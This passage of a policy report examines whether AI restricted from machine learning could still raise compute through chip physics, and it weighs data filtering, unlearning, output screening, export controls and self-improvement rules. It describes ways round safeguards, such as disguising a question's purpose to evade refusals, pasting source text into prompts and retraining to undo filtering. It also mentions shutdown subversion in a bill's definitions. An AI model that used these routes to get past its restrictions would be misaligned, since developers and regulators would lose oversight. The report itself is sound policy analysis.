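Better chips can also increase the value of existing algorithms. *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?* (Davidson, 2026) illustrates this with invented numbers for *mixture of experts*, a design that uses only part of the model for each token. The design might make training 1.1 times as efficient at 10^20 FLOP but four times as efficient at 10^25. Developers who moved from the smaller scale to the larger would gain an extra factor of 3.6 in training efficiency without new research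 on algorithms.

Davidson concludes that this dependence on scale counts against a software-only explosion, but probably only slightly. He guesses that companies measure their algorithmic progress every few months. If so, compute changes little between measurements, and growing scale barely inflates the results. Outsiders can't easily check this guess, and Davidson asks AI companies to publish the data needed to test it.

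## Whether compute-relevant results can be separated from other physics

An AI without machine learning knowledge can still improve chips, and better chips can speed up research on algorithms. To prevent this, a developer could also withhold knowledge of computer hardware. Experiments with other subjects suggest that developers can keep specific facts out of a model. But much of the physics behind chips also explains solar cells, lasers and medical scanners, and a capable AI could work out a good deal of what its developers left out.

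### Where developers could put the barrier

- **Filtering training data.** Before training, a program removes documents about hardware, so the model never reads them.
- **Refusing questions.** Developers train the model to decline requests about hardware, or a separate program blocks them.
- **Screening outputs.** The AI works on whatever it likes, and reviewers check each result before anyone else sees it.

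Refusal is the easiest of these to get around, because a question doesn't have to reveal its purpose. An engineer looking for a better metal for chip wiring can ask which metals still conduct well in films 5 nm thick, without mentioning chips.

Filtering training data can make refusals more reliable, but only for broad subjects. In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford (2026) removed medical text from the training data of small language models and then taught them to refuse medical questions. With the best filtering method, a model made twice as many correct refusals as an unfiltered model given the same refusal training. But the filtered models were poor at distinguishing branches of medicine. A model trained without text about chips might likewise struggle to tell whether a question about thin films concerned chips or solar cells.

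### What filtering has achieved

O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Ignorance*, trained models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch. For some of them, they removed text on topics related to biological weapons, in up to two stages:

1. A keyword list picked out documents containing at least two suspicious terms, such as "pathogen". About 8% of the documents matched.
2. A small neural network read those documents and decided which ones to remove. The strictest version skipped this stage and removed them all.

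Filtering took less than 1% of the compute used for training. The filtered models scored at chance on the removed subject when they had to judge possible answers one at a time, and O'Brien and colleagues found no loss in unrelated subjects. The models also resisted further training on 300 million tokens of text about the removed subject, over ten times as much as models protected by other methods could withstand. But they answered well when the question came with a passage containing the answer, so an engineer could get around a hardware filter by pasting a textbook chapter on transistors into the prompt.

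Rathi and Radford got a stronger effect by removing individual words and phrases instead of whole documents. Their largest model, with 1.8 billion parameters, predicted medical text only as well as an unfiltered model trained with 1/7,000 of the compute. Removing whole documents was equivalent to training with about 1/30 of the compute. Performance fell slightly on biology but not on more distant subjects.

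Anthropic's own filter had a smaller effect. *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering* (Chen, Tucker and colleagues, 2025) reports that it lowered a model's score on questions about chemical, biological and nuclear weapons from 33.7% to 30.8%. Guessing gives 25%, so the model lost a third of its advantage over chance. Stricter filtering mostly reduced the model's performance in ordinary chemistry and biology.

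The Chinese company Moonshot had the least success, though with a far more capable model. Before releasing Kimi K3.1 Pro in October 2026, it removed material related to cyberattacks from part of the training. *Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Maier, 2026) describes a test that gave the model three attempts to break into software such as the Linux kernel. A version trained without the cuts solved 90.5% of the tasks, and the released model solved 81%. The previous model, K3, had solved 33.3% (Constantin, 2026, *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*). The cuts therefore removed only about a sixth of the improvement over K3.

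This was a weaker intervention than filtering from the start. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* describes the model as a further-trained version of K3, so it kept whatever hacking knowledge K3 had. Moonshot also left general coding tasks in the training, and skill at coding carries over to finding flaws in code.

O'Brien and colleagues suggest that filtering works for precise knowledge that comes from a small share of the training documents. Some chip knowledge fits that description, such as the exact settings of an etching machine, and a filter could probably keep it from an AI. The physics of electrons in thin films doesn't fit the description, because it appears throughout science. An AI that understands this physics has general knowledge it could apply to chips, much as a model that can code has skills it could apply to hacking even if it has read little about the subject.

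### Facts that an AI can work out

Marosi and Antal (2026), in *General progress substitutes for specific training data in language models*, used chess to test whether a model can fill in what its training left out. They trained models only on games in which neither king was ever in check (under attack), then showed them the first check in other games. Among the legal replies, the models ranked the player's actual move highest in 65% to 68% of games, nearly as often as models trained on all kinds of games (68% to 71%).

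The models lacked the rule that a player must respond to a check. In a related experiment, models could read the replies to check but did not learn to predict them. One of these models gave 48% of its probability to moves that ignored the check, compared with 2% for a fully trained model. When Marosi and Antal restored the missing training, the most advanced models caught up using less than 1% of the data that a new model would need, or 3% to 8% including a warm-up period. The models needed 2.4 to 16 times as much data to learn an invented rule of equal difficulty, so they had already learned part of the real one.

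A filter on hardware might work the same way. The AI would know how electrons scatter in thin metal films, but not that anyone wanted thinner wires. A single sentence in a request could tell it this, just as a specification can replace machine learning knowledge in chip design. With the thin-film formula given earlier, an AI could rank metals for chip wires without having read about chips.

Discoveries relevant to chips can come from general physics. In 2013 theorists calculated from quantum mechanics that boron arsenide should conduct heat about as well as diamond. Five years later, laboratories measured its thermal conductivity as lower than diamond's but about three times copper's, which made the crystal a candidate for cooling chips. The calculation required knowledge of how atoms vibrate, not of computers. CTC Sentinel (2026), a journal on terrorism published at West Point, makes a similar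 point about chemistry, arguing that an AI trained to reason like a chemist with a doctorate will understand explosives.

Developers could remove more text, but the amount they would have to remove grows quickly. In *Probing Factual Knowledge Transfer with Training Data Interventions* (2026), researchers deleted the Persian sentences that linked the two halves of a fact, and the model still got many of the facts right in Persian. Deleting every sentence about the fact's subject worked better. To keep a model from learning that hafnium dioxide is a good insulator for transistors, developers might therefore have to remove all text about hafnium dioxide, including text about its use in lens and mirror coatings.

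*Unlearning*, which means training a finished model to forget, has the same difficulty. *Do LLMs Really Forget?* (2025) criticises unlearning methods for deleting individual facts while ignoring how a model's knowledge is connected.

*DETER* (Glarou and Jaggi, 2026) describes a newer method that combines filtering with active suppression. Medical text is filtered out of the training data, and at regular intervals during training the model is trained to predict some of the removed text poorly. At one billion parameters, an attacker needed 2.1 million tokens of medical text to undo the treatment, 20 times as many as after filtering alone, but 2.1 million tokens is still only about 0.01% of the model's original training data. The method suits medicine because much of medicine consists of facts that a model can learn only by reading them. Suppressing semiconductor physics would also make an AI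 worse at designing solar cells.

### Sorting eight results

If developers can't keep the AI ignorant, they could let it do all kinds of physics and hold back the results that would increase compute. They would need a rule for identifying those results. Under a topic rule, they might withhold everything about semiconductors or computers. Under a use rule, they might withhold everything that its discoverers intend for computers. The table applies both rules to eight hypothetical results, starting with the one most specific to computing.

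| Result | Main uses outside computing | Topic rule | Use rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Circuit for multiplying 4-bit numbers | almost none | withhold | withhold |
| Photoresist for extreme ultraviolet light | almost none | withhold | withhold |
| Metal that conducts well in 5 nm films | few | release, if the paper is about metals | withhold, if the team wants chip wires |
| Heat-spreading crystal | lasers, radar, electric cars | release | depends on the team |
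| Faster equation solver | weather forecasts, aircraft design | release | release |
| Superconductor | medical scanners, fusion magnets | release | release |
| Battery electrolyte | cars, phones, power grids | release | release |
| Semiconductor for solar panels | solar power | withhold | release |

The topic rule wrongly holds back the solar panel material, which does little for compute, and wrongly lets through a metal that might replace copper in chips. The use rule avoids both mistakes as long as the discoverers know what their result is for and say so honestly.

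Discoverers often can't know whether a result will matter for computing. Chemists studied hafnium dioxide decades before anyone made a chip. A rule that sorts results by intended use can also classify the same crystal differently depending on whether a chip company or a laser company asked for it.

The equation solver is the hardest case because both rules allow its release, yet it could speed up chip design, mask correction and perhaps the training of AI models. Simulated annealing similarly came from the physics of cooling metals and became a method for chip layout.

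A better rule would judge each result by how much it could change each term in the compute formula, regardless of who found it. For example, reviewers could hold back results about any metal whose product of resistivity and electron path length is lower than copper's. They would also need a threshold, such as a 1% gain in compute, because even a better battery slightly increases the power a data centre can use. Applying the rule takes expert knowledge of chips, so a domain-restricted AI that lacked hardware knowledge could not screen its own results.

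### Screening 100,000 results

Suppose the AI produces 100,000 results, of which 1% are compute-relevant, and a screen correctly classifies 95% of the relevant results and 95% of the rest. The screen flags 950 of the 1,000 relevant results and misses 50. It also wrongly flags 4,950 of the other 99,000, so only about 16% of the 5,900 flagged results are relevant.

Changing the screen reduces one kind of error at the expense of the other:

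| Screen | Relevant results missed | Other results withheld |
|---|---|---|
| 95% accurate on both kinds | 50 | 4,950 |
| Catches 99%, but clears only 80% of the rest | 10 | 19,800 |
| 95% accurate, with an equally accurate second check of everything flagged | 98 | 248 |

The last row assumes that the two checks make unrelated mistakes. In practice, a discovery with no obvious use in computing could fool both.

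Whether 50 misses matter depends on how value is distributed across the results. If each relevant result raised E, the FLOP per joule, by 0.1%, all 1,000 together would multiply it by 2.7, which equals over seven months of growth in training compute. The 50 missed results would raise it by 5%, or about 11 days of growth, so the screen would work very well. But if one discovery accounted for half of the total gain on a logarithmic scale and the screen missed it, E would still rise 1.6-fold. The discoveries that open a new technology may also be the ones whose uses are hardest to foresee.

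An accuracy of 95% may be optimistic too. Chen and colleagues built a classifier that did best on artificial test documents. When they added it as a second step in filtering real training data, the filter stopped working, and the model's score on weapons questions rose slightly.

### Earlier attempts at secrecy

Under the US Invention Secrecy Act of 1951, the patent office must order an application kept secret if an interested government agency decides that publishing it would harm national security. The office can neither publish the application nor grant a patent while the order is in force (Federal Register, 2025). An order lasts a year, can be renewed, and can cover inventions that the government neither owns nor controls.

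Patent secrecy orders work roughly like a rule about effects, applied case by case, and they affect very few inventions. The Federation of American Scientists (2017) reported 132 new orders in the 2017 fiscal year and 5,784 in force at the end of it. IPWatchdog's *Patent Examiners’ Union Moves to Enjoin Trump from Barring Membership* (2025) gives a lower figure of about 50 a year, out of 600,000 applications. It also quotes a former patent commissioner as saying that the work involves only a few dozen of the patent office's roughly 10,000 employees.

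If 1% of applications were compute-relevant, a similar system would have to issue 6,000 orders a year, more than the total in force in 2017. The inventions would also be harder to recognise, since the military use of a new weapon is usually more obvious than the computing use of a heat-spreading crystal.

US law instead restricts nuclear information by topic. Under the Atomic Energy Acts of 1946 and 1954, data on nuclear weapons and the production of their fuel are "born secret", or classified from the moment they exist. The government interprets this to include data that a private citizen works out from public sources.

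Physics is hard to keep secret when people can derive it, as two episodes show. In the 1960s, a US weapons laboratory asked a few young physicists with no experience of nuclear weapons to design a bomb from public information, and they produced a credible design. In 1979, the government went to court to stop the magazine *The Progressive* from printing an article on how the hydrogen bomb works. The writer had relied on unclassified sources, and the government dropped the case after another publication printed similar information.

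Secrecy has probably slowed the spread of nuclear weapons, partly because a design is useless without enriched uranium or plutonium. Chipmaking has comparable bottlenecks in factories and lithography machines, which governments can control through trade rules. But although nuclear weapons are a much narrower subject than computing, the US still had to release a lot of information about reactors in the 1950s so that companies could build power stations.

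### What the exclusion would cost

The harm done by an output screen is fairly easy to estimate. In the example, the screen wrongly withholds 5% of the results that have nothing to do with compute. Many of the 950 correctly withheld results would also have other uses, so patients or drivers might wait longer for a better scanner or car. Developers can limit this harm by delaying results instead of suppressing them, and releasing each one when its risks are better understood. Other researchers may find the same things in the meantime, so a screen mostly delays access to them.

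Filtering the training data does more harm because it also affects the AI's abilities in neighbouring subjects. In Glarou and Jaggi's one-billion-parameter model, ordinary filtering raised the error on medical questions by 1.27 and on biology questions by 0.44, about a third as much. Adding suppression raised them by 4.09 and 0.59, so the damage was more concentrated on medicine. Transistors and solar cells rely on much of the same theory, so the harm to neighbouring subjects would probably be worse in physics. A filter strict enough to block chip research could also remove much of the physics of solids, the largest branch of physics.

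A developer who wants a tighter restriction may do better to permit only a narrow subject than to permit all of physics except hardware. An AI limited to vaccines or earthquake prediction would contribute little to chips, but the developer would lose most of the benefits that make a physics AI attractive. Some subjects that look safe are also not safe. Fusion research, for example, could eventually raise P, the power available to data centres.

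Withholding more knowledge blocks more of the route, but the knowledge that is easiest to remove, such as circuit designs and factory details, is also the easiest for human engineers to supply.

### Two tests

Nobody appears to have tried to remove computer hardware from what a model knows about physics. Marosi and Antal come closest to removing a branch of physics. They studied models trained without documents on astronomy, but measured how quickly the models learned astronomical terms rather than what the models could derive.

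A direct test of filtering would need three models of the same size. One would learn from a full scientific library, another from the same library without hardware, and a control from the library with an equal amount of random text removed. All three would then get two sets of problems:

1. **Chip problems in neutral language**, such as ranking ten metals by how well they conduct in films 5 nm thick.
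2. **Neighbouring problems** on solar cells, batteries and magnets.

Researchers would also give the filtered model a page explaining what chips need, to see how far it catches up. Filtering works if the model does about as well on the other problems but much worse on the chip problems, and stays behind on those after reading the page. The researchers should repeat the test with models of several sizes, since Marosi and Antal found that better models need less data to regain a missing skill. Telling an ordinary model to ignore what it knows would not be a substitute for filtering. *Time Machine Experiments* (2026) warns that telling models to forget everything after a certain date is unreliable.

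Output screening needs to be tested on historical papers, because the hard part is foreseeing how a result will be used. A model trained only on text from before 1990 could classify thousands of materials papers from that period as compute-relevant or not, and researchers could compare its classifications with the materials that chip makers later adopted. Human experts and current AI models couldn't do the classifying because they already know which materials were adopted.

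Such models exist, though with earlier cut-off dates. Talkie, described in *Time Machine Experiments*, has 13 billion parameters and was trained on 260 billion tokens published before 1930. *A Language Model from 1913* (2026) shows how to check whether later text leaked into the training data, by measuring the probability a model assigns to descriptions of 2,344 events from 1700 to 2025. If none leaked, the probability should fall for events after the cut-off.

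Hafnium dioxide would be a good case to include in the screening test, because its first promising transistor tests came several years after 1990.

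## Export controls and self-improvement rules applied to chip design

If developers can't reliably identify the results that would increase compute, governments could try to stop those results from spreading. The United States already requires licences to export some chip design software and know-how, and several proposals would restrict AI that improves AI. The export rules cover part of what a domain-restricted AI could produce, but they exempt nearly all open science. Most self-improvement rules concern an AI's own abilities or its developer's progress, so they could miss an AI that only designs better chips.

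### What the export rules cover

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the US Commerce Department, keeps a list of items that need a licence for export to certain countries. The list includes "technology", which in these rules means information needed to develop, make or use an item. A written recipe for a chip material can therefore need a licence, just as a machine can.

BIS's *Implementation of Certain 2021 Wassenaar Arrangement Decisions on Four Section 1758 Technologies* (2022) added design software for *gate-all-around* transistors to the export control list. In these transistors, the gate completely surrounds the channel, so it controls the current better. BIS considers this design key to manufacturing at 3 nm and below. The control applies only to software "specially designed" for chips with these transistors, and only if it turns RTL code into a finished layout or optimises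 power or timing.

AI systems now help with both jobs. But a general-purpose language model that edits RTL would probably fall outside the control, because nobody designed it for one type of transistor. BIS acknowledged that it can be hard to tell what a design program is specially designed for, and asked companies which features matter most for these chips.

The same rule added controls on wafers of gallium oxide and diamond, and on a combustion method that could make gas turbines over 10% more efficient. BIS chose them for their military value, but gas turbines also power data centres. In October 2022, BIS imposed much broader controls on advanced chips, computers that contain them and some chipmaking equipment (BIS, 2022).

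Technology can count as exported without leaving the country. If a company in California shows a controlled recipe to a visiting Chinese engineer, the law treats this as a *deemed export* to China. The rule does not apply to permanent US residents.

Two exemptions cover most academic physics. The first is for published information, which anyone can obtain without restriction, even though publication spreads a discovery most widely. The second is for the results of *fundamental research*, meaning research in science, engineering or mathematics that people intend to publish and have not agreed to keep secret. A university group that used AI to find a better wiring metal could send its results anywhere if it planned to publish them, while a chip company that did not plan to publish the same discovery might need a licence to export it.

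### The 2025 letters and the Cadence case

Three companies, Synopsys, Cadence and Siemens, sell most of the world's advanced chip design software. On May 23, 2025, BIS wrote to Cadence and Siemens. According to Cadence's filing, quoted by Export Compliance Daily (2025), Cadence now needed a licence to supply design software and technology whenever a party to the deal was in China or was a Chinese military user elsewhere. The letter covered far more software than the 2022 control. *A statement from Tony Hemmelgarn* (Hemmelgarn, 2025) confirmed that Siemens had restricted access to the software.

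Synopsys (2025) received its letter from BIS on May 29, a day after issuing a financial forecast, and suspended the forecast. The law firm Kirkland & Ellis (2025) explains that BIS can privately inform a company that it needs a licence, and that such letters had traditionally named particular buyers. This time, BIS treated all of China as a risk.

BIS withdrew the restrictions on July 2, after the US and China reached a trade agreement. Synopsys (2025) and Cadence (in a filing quoted by TipRanks) began restoring access that day. Cadence's restriction had lasted 40 days, which is short compared with the nine months or more it takes to design a chip. A control that a government can impose and drop during trade talks is also a poor basis for long-term safety policy.

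On July 28 Cadence agreed to plead guilty to conspiring to break export rules by selling to China's National University of Defense Technology. The US had put the university on its *Entity List* of restricted foreign buyers in February 2015. The university's supercomputers were believed to support nuclear weapons research. The Justice Department's *Cadence Design Systems Agrees To Plead Guilty And Pay Over $140 Million* describes how staff at Cadence's Chinese subsidiary sold to the university under an alias. The subsidiary's head of sales in China told colleagues to use the university's real name only in Chinese characters.

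BIS (2025) lists 56 violations by Cadence between 2015 and 2020, involving exports worth $45.3 million. BIS settlement papers show that the sales included design software in the same broad category as the software covered by the 2025 letters. Cadence needed a licence because of who the buyer was, not because the software was unusually advanced. Its export control officer warned staff on the day the university went on the list, yet the sales continued for five years. An AI company would find it harder to comply because it would have to check both the customer and the content of each answer.

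### The rules in late 2026

BIS's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), which took effect on November 19, deals mainly with chips, data centres and factories. It requires a licence to supply advanced AI chips to data centres that provide large amounts of compute to companies based in China or other countries under a US arms embargo. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) notes that the rule also adds licence requirements for advanced chips and related software and technology going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil.

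Restricting design software gives Chinese companies a reason to develop their own. The largest Chinese supplier, Empyrean, has been on the Entity List since December 2024. As of 2025 its tools were stronger for analogue circuits and displays than for advanced processors.

Free academic software can replace some commercial chip design tools, and export controls don't cover it because it is published. In chip layout, the academic tool RePlAce nearly matched Cadence's commercial tool on power consumption, so a designer who lost access to Cadence would lose little at that step. The designer would lose more when checking a complete design and fitting it to a particular factory's process.

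### When an AI writes a controlled recipe

Suppose a US company runs a physics AI on its own servers, and an engineer in China asks it how to grow better gallium oxide wafers. The AI replies with a recipe of temperatures, gases and cooling rates. BIS's list includes technology for making these wafers, so a person who emailed an unpublished recipe to China would normally need a licence.

The exporter would be the company whose servers transmitted the answer, because the AI is not a legal person and the engineer has not sent anything out of the United States. The Cadence case supports this reading, since Cadence was responsible even for software that university staff downloaded themselves from its portals. But Cadence knew what its portals contained, whereas possibly nobody at the AI company has seen the recipe. If the servers were in a third country, US rules would apply only if the recipe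 counted as American, which is unclear for text that an American model writes abroad.

Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* discusses two legal theories that could apply. The first is that giving a foreigner access to a model is itself an export. The essay finds this doubtful because users see only the model's answers, not its weights or code, and because BIS has treated cloud computing as a service outside the rules. The government could reply that a user who collects enough answers can train a copy of the model.

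The law professor Alan Rozenshtein has suggested the second theory, that a single answer might count as technology if someone needs its information to develop a controlled item. This theory fits the gallium oxide recipe better, because the answer clearly reaches the engineer. But until the AI produces an answer, the engineer has only potential access to it, which BIS does not count as an export. The company would therefore have to screen each answer as the AI produced it.

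The government tried the first theory in June 2026, for reasons unrelated to chips. The Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to deny all foreign nationals access to two models, Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Fortune (2026) reported that the order covered Anthropic's own non-citizen employees. The law firm Greenberg Traurig calls it the first known order of its kind and says the government was concerned about a way around the safeguards on cybersecurity tasks. Anthropic could not check every user's nationality, so it shut the models down for everyone. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* (2026) calls the order's breadth unprecedented.

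Commerce lifted the order after 18 days, according to Cyber Security News' *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026). If Commerce issued a similar order for a physics AI, customers everywhere could lose access, including those working on medicines or batteries.

If an AI's recipe only repeats published papers, the exemption for published information should cover it. But a capable AI may take the best temperature from one paper and the best gas mixture from another, then calculate a cooling rate that nobody has reported. The temperature and gas mixture are exempt, but the cooling rate is new information even though every source was public. A regulator would have to compare the recipe with the whole literature to see which parts were new.

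If the developer has published the model's weights, the engineer can download them and run the model in China. The recipe then never crosses a border, so nobody has exported it. Publishing the weights may also be exempt, since the rules do not cover widely available software. Khawam (2026), in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*, observes that developers lose control of their models once they publish the weights.

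The table gives the most likely result in each case, though no settled law covers recipes written by AI.

| How the engineer gets the recipe | Likely position under US rules |
|---|---|
| From US servers, repeating published papers | exempt |
| From US servers, with new information | export by the company, if the answer counts as technology |
| The same, while visiting the US | deemed export |
| From a research group that intends to publish it | exempt |
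| From public weights run in China | no export of the recipe |

### The control on model weights

The US briefly planned to control exports of the AI models themselves. In January 2025 BIS added the weights of some advanced models to its export control list. The control applied to unpublished weights of models trained with 10^26 FLOP or more, about half the compute of the 100-day run at the 100 MW site in the first section. According to the law firm King & Spalding, it also covered weights trained abroad on chips made with US technology.

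The control had no practical effect. On May 13, 2025, two days before companies had to comply, BIS announced that it would not enforce the rule, as Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Artificial Intelligence Diffusion as Biden Exits* (2025) records. BIS formally removed the control in November 2026.

Even if BIS had enforced it, the control would have done little to block the hardware route. A specialised physics AI might need less than 10^26 FLOP to train, and the company could have kept the weights at home while letting people abroad use the model. A new licensing system might also face a constitutional challenge, because it is unclear whether weights count as speech. *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights* (Vagle, 2026) recommends building in free speech protections whether or not they do.

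### Whether rules on self-improvement reach hardware

*Recursive self-improvement* usually means AI that builds better AI. An AI that designs better chips does this indirectly, so whether a rule covers it depends on how the rule defines the term.

In September 2026 Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar announced a bill to ban superintelligent AI and pause advanced AI development until a new regulator has set rules (Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders' *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*). Their summary of the bill, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, defines a system as superintelligent if it matches or exceeds human cognitive abilities "across a broad range of domains or tasks", can easily be modified to do so, or could plan and carry out the disempowerment of humanity. Gizmodo's *Bernie Sanders Calls for Global Ban on AI ‘Superintelligence’*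 adds that the ban would include systems with dangerous abilities such as subverting shutdown commands.

Neither definition covers how an AI's discoveries affect other AI systems. A domain-restricted AI could make every data centre more efficient without meeting the second definition. Whether it would meet the first is less clear, because physics and engineering involve a broad range of tasks even if they are few domains. The words "easily be modified" could also matter. Developers could quickly remove a general model's refusals to discuss machine learning, but a model that never learned the subject would need further training, so filtering the subject out of its training data might help keep it legal.

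The pause on advanced AI development could stop a company from training a physics AI, depending on how the final bill defines "advanced". Casar has since called a narrower ban on recursive self-improvement a priority for the next Congress. That ban's effect on chip research would depend on whether "building better AI" included building the hardware it runs on.

In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, suggests waiting perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. If helping build the next model includes designing chips, the wait would add two or three months to a process that already takes more than a year. If it doesn't, a company could use the new model to design chips immediately.

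AI companies' own safety policies have defined self-improvement in different ways. These definitions come from 2025 versions, and the companies revise their policies often:

- **OpenAI** set its "high" level at a model that helped each of its researchers as much as a capable mid-career research engineer would. This is mainly a test of work on AI models, and a chip designer at another company would not count.
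- **Google DeepMind** asked whether people had used a model to speed up AI development so much that progress was substantially faster than in the past. Read literally, this includes hardware.
- **Anthropic** set its highest level at the ability to greatly accelerate growth in effective compute, to roughly a thousandfold a year for the world's most capable model. Better chips count towards effective compute, so this also includes hardware.

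Anthropic's level, 1,000-fold growth in effective compute a year, is very hard to reach through chips alone. By the estimates used earlier, effective compute grows 42-fold a year. Chip speed contributes a factor of 1.41, and everything else contributes a factor of about 30. Chip speed would have to grow about 34-fold a year to bring the total to 1,000-fold. In the earlier example, where AI doubled the pace of chip improvement, the total reached only 59-fold.

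That threshold may be sensible, since 59-fold growth is not very different from 42-fold. But gains well below it can add up over several years, and a company that watches only for sudden acceleration would miss them.

### Controlling factories and chips instead of knowledge

The alternative is to control the chipmaking machines and leave the knowledge unrestricted. Every chip has to be made in a factory, whether an AI or a person designed it, and a few companies such as ASML and TSMC dominate advanced production. A regulator that oversees these companies doesn't need to know who made a discovery or what they intended to use it for.

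BIS already enforces export controls through chip factories. A factory that makes an advanced logic chip must presume that the chip is for a data centre and needs a licence, unless it can show otherwise. The November 2026 rule leaves chip designers in restricted countries fewer ways to overcome that presumption. A Chinese company that used AI to design an excellent accelerator would still have to pass this check at any factory that follows US rules.

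Large collections of chips are also easier to measure than ideas. The new limit on remote access to a data centre is 12 million units of *total processing performance*, which is a chip's speed, in trillions of operations per second, multiplied by the number of bits in each operation. An H100 does about 1,000 trillion 16-bit operations per second, which gives 16,000 units, so the limit equals about 750 H100s. They would draw about 1.25 MW, based on the first section's figures.

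The limit is on calculation speed, not electricity use, so better algorithms help a company stay below it but a more energy-efficient chip does not. If algorithmic efficiency grows tenfold a year, a company could use 750 H100s to do what required 7,500 a year earlier. BIS would have to lower the limit tenfold every year to keep up.

Hardware controls also have gaps. BIS confirmed in May 2026 that foreign subsidiaries of Chinese companies need licences for advanced chips. Tech Times' *BIS Closed China AI Chip Loophole* (2026) reports that Chinese companies may have been able to buy Nvidia's Blackwell chips without licences for 18 months, though officials disagreed about whether there had been a gap. Companies could also rent chips in other countries instead of importing them. BIS (2026) gives this as its reason for the November rule, and Dille's *Commerce Department moves to close AI chip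 loophole* (2026) also describes the rule as closing a loophole. The rule came four years after the first broad chip controls, and it exempts systems that recommend products or posts, so officials still have to find out what a company uses its chips for.

These leaks can be at least partly repaired. A more basic objection is that export controls affect who gets compute, not how much of it exists. If a restricted AI found a way to make chips 10% more efficient, US companies could install the new chips without an export licence. The controls might keep some of the gain from China, but most leading AI developers could still use the hardware route.

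To limit total compute, governments would have to restrict domestic data centres too. A draft bill from the Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders (2026) would halt construction of new AI data centres. On its own, a construction ban would make chip research more valuable, because companies that could not add sites would rely on better chips to get more compute. The draft's ban on upgrading existing data centres would therefore also be necessary. An upgrade ban could close most of the hardware route, but it would also stop the ordinary growth in compute.

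Controls on factories also can't fully replace controls on knowledge. Chinese factories that print advanced chips with older lithography machines lose many of the chips to faults. If a physics AI supplied process recipes that reduced those faults, it would weaken the restrictions on advanced machines. Recipes that depend on one factory's private data are the easiest to protect, because few people have them.
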